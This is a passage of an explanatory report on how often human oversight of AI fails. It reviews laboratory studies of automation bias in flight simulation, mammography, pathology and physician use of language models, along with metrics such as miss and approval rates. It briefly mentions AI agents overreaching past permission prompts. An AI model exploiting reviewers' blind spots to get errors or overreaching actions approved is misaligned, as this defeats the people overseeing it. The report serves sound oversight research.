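# Estimating field failure rates of human oversight of AI from laboratory studies of automation bias

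## What is automation bias, and what would a failure rate for human oversight measure?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to assume nothing is wrong when the system gives no alert, instead of checking other available evidence. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because many plans for using AI safely depend on a reviewer, a person who checks an AI system's output or action and can reject it. If reviewers tend to go along with the system, they will miss some of its errors. Laboratory experiments have measured how often this happens, and people often quote the results as if they were the rate at which human oversight fails in practice. Whether they are depends first on what that rate counts.

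*Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) traces the term "automation bias" to Mosier and colleagues, who were studying pilots in a simulated flight. Skitka and colleagues then distinguished two types of mistake. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when a writer accepts a spelling checker's suggestion of "defiantly" for a mistyped "definitely". An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it, as when a writer types "form" for "from" and sends the email because the checker did not underline the word. In both cases, the writer could have caught the mistake by reading the sentence.

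Complacency means checking less than the task requires, whether or not an error results. A writer who no longer rereads emails because the checker has always caught everything is complacent even on days when the emails have no mistakes. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both.

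Alberdi and colleagues report Moray's objection that the word blames operators for what is often a fault of the tool. They also cite Wickens and Dixon's argument that people who know a tool is imperfect may still choose to rely on it, to save their attention for other work. In Alberdi and colleagues' own study of computer prompts for reading mammograms (breast X-rays), readers could show automation bias even when they said they mistrusted the tool. A tool can also cause misses without over-trust, because false prompts take up time and a hurried reader may not finish searching the film. So knowing that a reviewer missed an error is not enough to tell why.

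The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting good automated advice. For example, a driver might ignore a satnav's correct route because it led into a closed road last month. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people lose confidence in an algorithmic forecaster faster than in a human one after seeing both make the same mistake, and that they avoid the algorithm even after seeing it outperform the human. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares US military cadets with the general public, treats both tendencies as risks in military use of AI. It puts more weight on automation bias because current AI errors are often plausible falsehoods rather than obvious breakdowns.

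### Forms of oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. In one common arrangement, the AI system advises and a person decides. For example, the paper describes a hospital tool that highlights suspect regions on a head scan and scores the probability of a bleed, while a radiologist or emergency doctor makes the diagnosis.

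In other settings, the AI system acts only after a person approves each action. Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, worked this way by default until August 2026, when the company changed the default on several plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the "approval fatigue" that resulted from asking users to approve every command or file change.

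A person may also watch a running system and step in when something looks wrong, as the supervisor of a fleet of autonomous vehicles does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends a mix of approval checkpoints, monitoring and batch review for AI agents, because nobody can approve every step in a long chain of actions.

The arrangement affects which error to expect. Someone who approves a harmful command makes a commission error, while someone watching a dashboard that shows no alarm is more likely to make an omission error. Approvals can be counted individually, but monitoring is continuous, so its failure rate needs a defined unit, such as an hour, a journey or an action by the agent. Timing matters too, because noticing an error after it has caused a crash is not a useful catch. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the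 European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's institutions, concentrates on real-time oversight because the operator can still intervene before the output takes effect.

### Error frequency times miss rate

For an AI error to get through, the AI system has to get something wrong and the reviewer has to let it pass. The error frequency, $e$, is the share of the AI system's outputs or actions that are wrong. The miss rate, $m$, is the share of those errors that the reviewer lets through. The field failure rate, $F$, is the number of uncaught AI errors per reviewed decision in real work:

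$$F = e \times m$$

Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system to recommend a decision on each of 10,000 claims, and an official reviews every recommendation. The system is wrong on 2% of the claims, or 200. With a miss rate of 40%, the official catches 120 of these errors and misses 80. The field failure rate is 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.008, or 8 uncaught errors per 1,000 claims.

If the error frequency falls by half to 1% and the miss rate stays at 40%, the system makes 100 errors and the official misses 40. If the error frequency instead stays at 2% and the miss rate falls by half to 20%, the system makes 200 errors and the official again misses 40. The field failure rate is the same in both cases, although the official catches 60 errors in the first and 160 in the second. A low field failure rate therefore doesn't prove that the official reviews well.

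The halving also assumes that the official's miss rate stays the same when the system makes fewer errors. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) modelled the reading of mammograms with a computer aid in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, and they warn that readers might become less attentive if the aid becomes more dependable. If the official's miss rate rose from 40% to 60% as the system's errors halved, 60 errors would get through instead of 40. At 80%, as many errors would get through as before the system improved. Multiplying the miss rate by the error frequency is exact when both describe the same set of decisions, but it may not be when the miss rate comes from a laboratory and the error frequency from an office.

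The model of Strigini and colleagues also makes plain what $F$ leaves out. Write $M_f$ for a case on which the machine fails, $M_s$ for one on which it succeeds, and $H_f$ for a wrong decision by the human. Then

$$P(H_f) = P(H_f \mid M_s)\,P(M_s) + P(H_f \mid M_f)\,P(M_f)$$

The product $P(H_f \mid M_f)\,P(M_f)$ is the miss rate times the error frequency. The rest of the sum covers the person's wrong decisions when the machine was right, and it can be much larger. Strigini and colleagues give illustrative figures for "easy" mammograms of women who have cancer. Readers miss the cancer in 18% of the 7% of cases where the aid fails, and in 14% of the 93% where it succeeds. Per 100 such women, about 13 cancers are missed where the aid succeeded and about one where it failed.

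A miss rate also includes errors that automation bias didn't cause, because some cases are too hard for anyone to get right in the time allowed. Separating these out requires an unaided baseline, which is how often people err on the same cases without automated advice. If officials would get 30% of those 200 claims wrong without the advice, then the advice plausibly accounts for about ten percentage points of the 40% miss rate, and the difficulty of the claims accounts for the rest.

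### Four quantities with four denominators

Several other figures look like a miss rate and are often used as one. To distinguish them, suppose the official in the benefits office also wrongly rejects 196 (2%) of the 9,800 correct recommendations, and that the average uncaught error costs a claimant £500.

| Quantity | Numerator | Denominator | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | Wrong outputs accepted | All wrong outputs | 80 / 200 = 40% |
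| Approval rate | Outputs accepted, right or wrong | All outputs reviewed | 9,684 / 10,000 = 96.8% |
| Disagreement rate | Cases where the reviewer's answer differs from the AI system's | All cases where both gave an answer | 316 / 10,000 = 3.2% |
| Harm per case | Total harm from uncaught errors | All cases reviewed | £40,000 / 10,000 = £4 |

The approval rate is the easiest to collect, since software can log every click, but it is a very poor guide to misses. Even an official with perfect judgement would approve 98% of these recommendations. An official who rejected 316 claims at random would have the same approval rate as the official in the table, but would miss about 194 of the 200 errors instead of 80.

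Frequent agreement with a tool is not enough to show automation bias. Police in Durham, England, used a tool to score suspects' risk of reoffending. The EDPS calls this a classic case of automation bias, citing how frequently officers followed the score, but attentive officers would also have followed it frequently if the scores were mostly right.

The opposite confusion also occurs, when a miss rate is called an approval rate. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), for example, reports "approval rates" that count only actions in which an AI agent overreached, such as 96 approvals out of 238 in one condition. The denominator includes only actions that reached a permission prompt, so it leaves out overreach that a user's standing policy allowed without a prompt.

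When the reviewer can only approve or reject, the disagreement rate is 100% minus the approval rate. It becomes a separate measure when reviewers give their own answers, as radiologists do. The disagreement rate counts helpful and harmful disagreements together. Of the official's 316 disagreements, 120 fixed an error and 196 created one.

Harm per case depends on which errors get through as well as how many. If the same 80 misses cost £50 each, the harm would be 40p per claim instead of £4. A full account would add the harm from the 196 sound recommendations that the official rejected. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, a reviewer who lowers the miss rate by catching more of the trivial errors has achieved very little.

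A log is enough to calculate approval and disagreement rates, but calculating the miss rate also requires knowing when the AI system was wrong. Experimenters know this because they planted the errors. The benefits office doesn't, because an error that nobody caught looks the same in its records as a correct recommendation. Appeals would reveal some of the 80. To estimate the rest, the office could have experts redo a sample of claims, including accepted ones, or use seeded errors, which are known errors placed in the work to see whether the reviewer catches them.

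Even a true miss rate is only half a description of the reviewer. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that, without a limit or cost on false alarms, rejecting everything would catch every error. Researchers therefore pair the hit rate $H$ (the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, or $1 - m$) with the false-alarm rate $FA$ (the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects). Signal detection theory, a statistical treatment of telling signals from noise, uses the pair to separate a reviewer's skill from the reviewer's willingness to reject. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

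$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(FA)\right]$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A higher sensitivity $d'$ means that someone tells right from wrong outputs better, and a higher criterion $c$ means that they are more reluctant to reject. The official with $H = 0.60$ and $FA = 0.02$ has a $d'$ of about 2.3 and a $c$ of about 0.9. The official who rejects at random has a $d'$ of zero.

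If the real official's sensitivity stays the same and $c$ falls to zero, the miss rate drops from 40% to about 12%, and only 25 errors get through. But the false-alarm rate rises to about 12% as well, so the official now rejects some 1,220 sound recommendations instead of 196. The official has become more willing to reject recommendations but no better at telling sound ones from wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which puts language models in the reviewer's role, explains its measures with a more extreme example, a 1% miss rate and a 58% false-alarm rate.

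### Who wants the number

Regulators want this failure rate because the law increasingly relies on human oversight. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) note in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that legislation and ethical guidelines around the world call for oversight that reliably reduces risk, and the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems. The EDPS warns that adding a human does not by itself ensure better outcomes. When an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated. In the formula, this means $m = 1$ and $F = e$.

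Before a hospital has used an AI tool, it faces the question of how often human oversight of that tool will fail. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) cites the World Health Organization's principle that the final decision should remain with humans. That principle protects patients only to the extent that those humans catch errors. Strigini and colleagues observe that deciding to adopt a screening aid means extrapolating from a trial to "an educated guess about the effects in the field".

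AI developers need to know how many bad actions their permission prompts stop. If an agent attempted 200 bad actions in 10,000 and users stopped 120 of them, removing the prompts without a replacement would let those 120 through. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* defends the change partly with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers, which compared how well human review and the company's automated alternative caught dangerous commands.

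The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the broadest current summary of the evidence, gives no general figure. It says that people show automation bias "in some contexts", and that the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability. The report cites aviation and monitoring studies for both omission and commission errors, and newer work on AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. Its main example is a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when correcting took extra effort or when they held a favourable view of AI. The report calls human oversight essential in some safety-critical applications, but says that automation bias and the speed of human decisions limit it. It also says that researchers have little access to data on how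 people use AI systems in practice, which would be needed to estimate a field failure rate.

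## What have laboratory experiments on automation bias measured?

Experimenters know which advice was wrong, but many of the percentages they publish are not miss rates. The same reviewer can also produce very different percentages depending on how the experimenter sets up the task.

Take the official in the benefits office again, who let through 80 of the AI system's 200 errors in 10,000 claims and would have got 60 of those 200 claims wrong without advice. Suppose those 60 go wrong either way, so that the advice spoils 20 answers that would have been right. Experimenters have three main ways of measuring this:

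- They can compare work on the same cases with and without the aid, using either two groups of people or the same people twice. The official errs on 40% of the 200 claims with advice and on 30% without it, so the effect is 10 percentage points.
- They can give advice on every case and compare accuracy when the advice is right with accuracy when it is wrong. The official decides correctly on 98% of the claims with a sound recommendation and 60% of those with a wrong one, a gap of 38 points.
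- They can ask for an answer, then show the advice, and count the switches from right to wrong. The official makes 20. That is 10% of the wrong recommendations, or 14% of the wrong recommendations on which the official's first answer was right, or 0.2% of all claims.

Someone who saw the 38, the 10 and the 0.2 in three different abstracts could easily think that they described three different people.

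### A simulated flight with and without an aid

Much of the later work builds on a flight simulation that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick ran with 80 undergraduates. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the set-up. Each student flew eight trials of a little over eight minutes. They gave most of their attention to keeping a drifting target centred with a joystick. They also had to press the correct button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone, which happened 100 times in all.

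Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. On six events the aid displayed nothing, so students could make an omission error. On another six it displayed a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted, so they could make a commission error. Skitka told the students that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always right. Students could therefore check the aid by glancing at another part of the same screen.

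On average, the aided students missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while the unaided students missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives (65%). Only one of them followed none, and 23% followed all six. The students guessed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so blind faith in the aid doesn't explain these errors very well.

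The 3% understates how often unaided students made mistakes. On the six critical events, Skitka counted any button press, even a wrong one, as a sign that the student had noticed the event. On the 88 routine events, only the correct response counted, and unaided students responded correctly to 82%. The two groups can still be compared on the critical events because the same scoring rule applied to both.

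Despite all these errors, the aided students did better overall. They responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for the unaided students. Both results can hold because the aid was right on 88 of the 100 events:

- On those 88, the aided students scored 83.03 and the unaided students 71.85, a gain of 11.2 events.
- On the six unannounced events, the aided students did worse by 2.3.
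- On the six events with wrong directives, they did worse by about 3.9. (Skitka gives no unaided figure here, since nobody can follow a directive that never appeared, but the totals imply that the unaided students got practically all six right.)

Subtracting the two losses from the gain leaves 5.0 events, the difference between the overall scores. Expressed as a field failure rate, the aid erred on 12% of events and the students missed 53% of those errors, so about 6.4 errors per 100 events went uncaught. An observer who knew only the 53% miss rate would probably have recommended switching the aid off, which would have lowered the students' scores.

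In the same figures, sound advice raised students' performance by about 13 percentage points per event, and wrong advice lowered it by about 52. If those effects stayed fixed, the aid would stop improving performance overall once it was wrong on about one event in five. But students might check a worse aid more carefully, which could change the effects.

### Watching for failures

In Skitka's experiment, students performed the task themselves with advice from an automated aid. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, studied people supervising a system that acted by itself. Participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automated system detected and fixed engine malfunctions. When the system failed to fix a malfunction, participants had to notice and step in.

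The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either 87.5% or about 56%, and alternated between the two levels for others. Participants detected 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. When the experimenters removed the steering and fuel management tasks, leaving only monitoring, participants caught nearly all of the failures.

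The miss rate for the same kind of failure on the same kind of display was 67%, 18% or close to zero, depending on the condition. The failures were equally easy to see in every condition, but the conditions differed in whether people had a reason to keep looking and the time to do it. This fits the emphasis on attention in the 2010 review of complacency and automation bias.

An earlier experiment by Thackray and Touchstone, reported in *Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task With and Without Computer Aiding* (1989), had people watch a simulated radar display for conflicts between aircraft. The aid failed twice per session, and people who had it were not reliably worse at detecting conflicts than people who didn't. Parasuraman and colleagues attribute this to the participants having only one task, and their own single-task result supports that explanation. A difference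 would also be hard to detect with only two failures per session, so the null result is weak evidence that the aid did no harm.

### Right advice against wrong advice

Later papers treat *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) as the landmark experiment on automation bias involving AI. In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for all of the first ten images, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

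| Readers | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps are very large, and even the most experienced group misrated more than half of the wrongly labelled images. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls the experiment the clearest estimate of automation bias available. It is clear evidence that wrong suggestions pull readers towards wrong ratings, but it doesn't isolate the size of that effect, because nobody read any of the images without a suggestion. The 60-point gap for inexperienced readers combines the harm from wrong suggestions, the help from right ones, and any difference in difficulty between the two sets of images. Sánchez also points out that the "AI" was simulated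 and erred far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the ratings.

Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received identical wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Dratsch and colleagues did not make this comparison, so some of the effect they measured may be the ordinary difficulty of disregarding advice rather than a bias specific to automation.

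Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, measured how often radiologists followed wrong AI recommendations, which is closer to a miss rate. Six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms three times: unaided, with AI, and with AI plus heat maps of the regions that influenced its output. The experimenters shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, which made them wrong but still plausible. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, readers who saw the recommendation before deciding followed the altered version in 65 of 180 cases, or 36%. With the heat maps, they followed it in 32 of 180, or 18%.

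Dratsch and colleagues and Pesapane and colleagues used the same task, the same rating scale and the same 30% share of wrong advice. On images where the AI's advice was wrong, readers had error rates of 55% to 80% in the Dratsch experiment and 36% in the Pesapane experiment. Some of the difference probably comes from the scoring, because the Dratsch figures include every wrong rating, while the Pesapane figure includes only cases in which readers followed the AI. Another possible reason is that the readers in the Pesapane experiment were breast specialists.

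The halving with heat maps is encouraging, but the heat-map phase came last, after the readers had seen every image twice. The gap of at least a month between phases limits memory of particular images but does not rule out growing familiarity with the AI's mistakes. With two readers at each level of experience, one person could account for the difference between juniors (42%) and seniors (30%).

Automation bias can also be tested with language models, which give their advice as an argument instead of a mark on an image that the reader can check. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using such models critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from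 ChatGPT-4o. One group received the recommendations unchanged. For the other, the experimenters inserted errors into three of the six.

Physicians given the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 20. The difference was 18 points for the top-choice diagnosis alone.

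The 14-point loss is an average over all six cases, but both groups received the same sound advice on three of them. If the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, it would average 28 points on those cases. Consulting the model was also optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. The effect on a physician who read a wrong recommendation was therefore probably larger still.

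However, the trial had no group without AI, so the 14-point loss is relative to physicians with good advice, who may have done better than they would have alone. The trial also had no physicians without the training, so, as Sánchez observes, it can't show whether the 20-hour course reduced the problem.

A later trial with a similar layout, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomised 72 physicians, who all faced errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light rating that combined the judgements of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The difference measures the benefit of a warning when half of the cases contain a planted error. It is not a rate of automation bias, although reviewers of the literature could easily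 list it alongside such rates.

### The same scans with and without AI

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) includes the unaided baseline that Dratsch and colleagues lacked. Nine radiologists examined 20 scans of the brain's arteries for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall that can burst. They read every scan once with a commercial AI tool and once without it, at least four weeks apart. Half of the scans contained at least one false AI finding, such as a normal loop in a vessel marked as an aneurysm.

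Kim and colleagues then looked at how readers rated those falsely marked spots. Without the AI, the three inexperienced readers called them "certainly normal" in 19 of 30 ratings. When they could see the AI's mark, they did so in 7 of 30, and they recommended a follow-up MRI 21 times instead of 9. Among the three moderately experienced readers, "certainly normal" ratings fell from 18 to 14, a drop that could be due to chance. Among the three very experienced readers, the number stayed at 19.

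The same inexperienced readers also gained the most from the tool. They found 69% of the real aneurysms alone and all of them with AI. Their specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 81% to 66%, though with so few readings the drop could be due to chance. As with Skitka's students, the harm and the benefit both came from the tendency to act on what the aid displayed.

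The drop from 19 to 7 is not a reliable count of commission errors, for two reasons. First, a reader who moved from "certainly not" to "likely not" an aneurysm had become less sure but was still right. Second, two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it, so a recommendation for another scan may reflect worry about a lawsuit as much as belief in the AI.

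Kim and colleagues tested false alarms. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested both false alarms and missed cancers. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, interpreted 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with a commercial AI tool. The set included 14 cancers that the tool had failed to mark and 14 healthy cases in which it had marked something.

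On the 14 unmarked cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with AI. The miss rate therefore rose from 29% to 61%, an omission effect of 32 percentage points among professional mammogram readers. The order of the readings is unlikely to explain this, since a second look at the same images should, if anything, have improved sensitivity.

Readers did better with the AI, however, on the 14 healthy cases that it falsely marked. They correctly cleared 39% of these cases with the AI and only 21% alone. The tool displayed a suspicion score out of 100 beside each mark. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces a healthy case with three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged something on it when working alone, but only two did so with the AI. The low scores may have reassured them, so that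 a technically false alarm worked as correct advice. The second look may also have helped, but the study had no group that read twice unaided, so its results cannot separate the two effects.

The eye-tracking data offer a partial explanation for the missed cancers. On those cases, readers fixated 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without it. This suggests a less active search, but the difference is small compared with the 32-point fall in sensitivity. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) lists the limitations that the researchers acknowledged: one vendor's software, few cases in which the AI correctly flagged nothing, and readers who were new to AI.

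### An answer first, then advice

The narrowest definition of automation bias counts only cases where someone gave up a right answer for a wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) applied this definition to 28 pathology staff, most with more than 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of cells that were tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first without AI and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen.

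Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of a clinical threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 assisted assessments, the first estimate was right, the AI's was wrong, and the second estimate was wrong. This gives the paper's automation bias rate of 7%.

The 560 assessments include those on which the AI was right, where this mistake is impossible. If the AI's estimate was on the wrong side of the line for four of the 20 images, 112 assessments came with wrong advice, and the 38 switches would be 34% of them. If it was wrong on ten images, the switches would be 14%. Rosbach and colleagues note that their 7% agrees with the 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other medical specialties, but this agreement means little unless the systems were also wrong about equally often.

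Some of the 38 switches between the two readings could reflect the pathologists' own inconsistency rather than the advice. Estimates of tumour cells by eye are known to vary, and a pathologist who says 27% one week might well say 23% two weeks later without any advice.

There were also 29 switches in which correct AI advice fixed a wrong first estimate. These were slightly outnumbered by the harmful switches at the 25% threshold, which matters for sequencing. Yet when participants had no time limit, their estimates were on average 11.7 points from the true percentage with AI, compared with 13.6 without it. The tool therefore looks much better when judged by average error than by switches across the threshold.

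Half of the assessments had a ten-second countdown. There were 19 bad switches with the countdown and 19 without, but the wrong answers were off by an average of 28 points instead of 19 when there was a countdown. A failure rate that counts errors but ignores their size would have shown no effect of time pressure.

Pesapane and colleagues also used this order for half of the altered cases, showing the AI's recommendation only after the radiologist had given a rating. Readers abandoned a correct rating for the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 cases, or 34%. When the recommendation came first, they followed it at almost the same rate, 36%. Giving their own rating first seems to have protected these six readers very little.

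Even readers who switch towards the AI's answer aren't always deferring to it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents gave their reasons for changing a rating after seeing AI output. Sometimes they trusted the AI over their own judgement, and about as often the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked. A count of switches doesn't distinguish between these reasons, but a reader who looks at the image again and then gets it wrong has checked the evidence, which is the opposite of what the definition of automation bias describes.

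### How far the spread follows the design

The headline rates in these experiments run from 7% to 80%, and a good part of that range comes from the choice of denominator and baseline. For omission errors, Skitka's students missed 41% of unannounced events, while the NHS readers missed 61% of unmarked cancers. After subtracting what each group missed without an aid, the effect is 38 percentage points for the students and 32 for the readers. The closeness of those two figures is probably partly luck, given how different the groups were, but the raw rates were further apart mostly because cancers are harder to see than a gauge in the red.

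Two experiments with identical designs could still produce quite different rates without either being mistaken. Parasuraman and colleagues changed the miss rate by about 50 percentage points just by varying the automation's reliability. Kim and colleagues found a large effect in residents but none in specialists who read the same scans under the same rules.

| Experiment | Design | Participants | Share of wrong advice | Quantity measured | Result |
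|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, omission | Separate groups with and without an aid | 80 students | 12 of 100 events (6 silent, 6 wrong) | Unannounced events missed | 41% aided, 3% unaided |
| Skitka, commission | Aided group only | 40 students | As above | Wrong directives followed | 65% |
| Thackray and Touchstone | With and without an aid | Laboratory volunteers | 2 failures per session | Conflicts detected | No reliable difference |
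| Parasuraman and colleagues | Constant or variable reliability | Laboratory volunteers | 12.5% to 44% | Automation failures missed | 67% constant, 18% variable, almost none as a single task |
| Kim and colleagues | Same readers with and without AI | 9 radiologists | 10 of 20 scans | False findings rated "certainly normal" | Inexperienced: 63% alone, 23% with AI. Very experienced: 63% both times |
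| Taib and colleagues | Same readers, first without and then with AI | 10 screening readers | 28 of 60 cases (14 silent, 14 false alarms) | Unmarked cancers missed (median) | 29% alone, 61% with AI |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Same readers, right and wrong advice | 27 radiologists | 12 of 40 images | Images rated wrongly | 18% to 20% with right advice, 55% to 80% with wrong advice |
| Qazi and colleagues | Separate groups, sound or partly wrong advice | 44 physicians | 3 of 6 cases in one group | Average reasoning score over all cases | 84.9% with sound advice, 73.3% with partly wrong advice |
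| Pesapane and colleagues, AI first | Advice before the reader's decision | 6 radiologists | 30% | Wrong recommendations followed | 36%, or 18% with heat maps |
| Pesapane and colleagues, AI second | Answer, then advice | 6 radiologists | 30% | Right-to-wrong switches per wrong recommendation | 34%, or 17% with heat maps |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Answer, then advice two weeks later | 28 pathology staff | Sizeable errors on about half of 20 images | Right-to-wrong switches per assessment, whether the advice was right or wrong | 7% |

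## Which differences between a laboratory and a workplace change the rate?

A miss rate measured in a laboratory would hold in a workplace only if the differences between the two settings had no effect on how people check, or if their effects cancelled out. Sánchez concludes that Dratsch and colleagues' mammography figures "cannot be generalized directly to practice", because the AI was simulated, its errors were unusually common and nothing was at stake.

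These are good reasons to distrust the figures, but the figures could be wrong in either direction. Radiologists will do worse at work than they did in the experiment if people miss more errors when errors are rare, but better if people try harder when a patient depends on them.

### How often the AI errs

Experimenters plant many errors because they could hardly measure a miss rate otherwise. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, gives a rate of three or four breast cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America. If an AI tool failed to mark 7% of them, a reader would encounter one unmarked cancer in about 4,000 mammograms and would have to read about 80,000 to encounter 20. Taib and colleagues gave their readers 14 in a set of 60.

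Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, came closer to real conditions with a flight simulation in which the automation failed only once per session. In the group that steered, managed fuel and monitored the engines at the same time, about half noticed the failure. They were better at noticing engine malfunctions when no automation was handling the engines.

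Each participant had one chance to notice, so the result is a share of people and not very precise. The detection rate is not obviously worse than the one Parasuraman and colleagues had found three years earlier, when participants under constant reliability noticed only a third of failures that were much more frequent. The two experiments differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that rare failures are easier to notice, but it doesn't support the idea that they are harder to notice either.

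Better evidence for that idea comes from visual search. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images made to resemble X-rays of luggage. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, reports that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when only 1% did. This rise in misses is called the prevalence effect. The leading explanation is that people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and demand more evidence before they report a target. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) adds that some misses are slips by people who have got used to pressing the "absent" button, but Kunar notes that the effect persists when experimenters remove such slips.

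Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one (the criterion $c$ rose by about 1.8 standard deviations on average), but their ability to recognise one (sensitivity $d'$) did not reliably change.

This need not be carelessness. Let $k$ be how many times worse it is to accept a wrong output than to reject a right one. At an error frequency of $e$, the criterion that keeps the total cost of mistakes lowest is

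$$c^* = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\frac{1-e}{e\,k}$$

Suppose the benefits official has a $d'$ of 2.3, both kinds of mistake count equally ($k = 1$), and the official uses the best criterion for each error rate. The official would then miss about 12% of errors if half of the recommendations were wrong, 22% if 30% were wrong, and 70% if 2% were wrong. At 2%, a more suspicious official would catch more errors, but would wrongly reject more than one additional sound recommendation, on average, for each additional error caught.

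In their 2010 review of complacency and automation bias, Parasuraman and Manzey argue that people should miss a larger share of automation failures at work than in experiments. People already miss many failures in experiments, where automation fails far more often than it does at work, and long spells of reliable service give them less reason to look. Kunar cites a related finding by Drew and colleagues that a wrong computer prompt did more damage when targets were rare than when they were common.

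The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it has gaps. In most prevalence experiments, the rare item was a tool or a tumour, and no AI system gave advice. Even in the experiment by Drew and colleagues, it was the targets that became rarer. Most of the comparisons that Caruso and colleagues collected had targets on 2% to 5% of trials. Very few went below 1%, though the rate may be that low in many working systems. Smaller studies also reported larger effects, which may mean that studies with weak results were less likely to be published.

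Feedback is a more serious problem for the argument. Caruso and colleagues found a considerably larger shift in the criterion when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. Each "correct, nothing there" confirms that targets are rare. In recent experiments on spotting road hazards and cancerous blood cells, the effect largely disappeared without feedback. Few reviewers at work learn at once whether they were right, so laboratories may exaggerate the effect. Still, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports the effect among radiologists in a working clinic. Rarer errors therefore probably do raise the miss rate at work, but we can't estimate the size of the increase from these experiments.

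### Months instead of minutes

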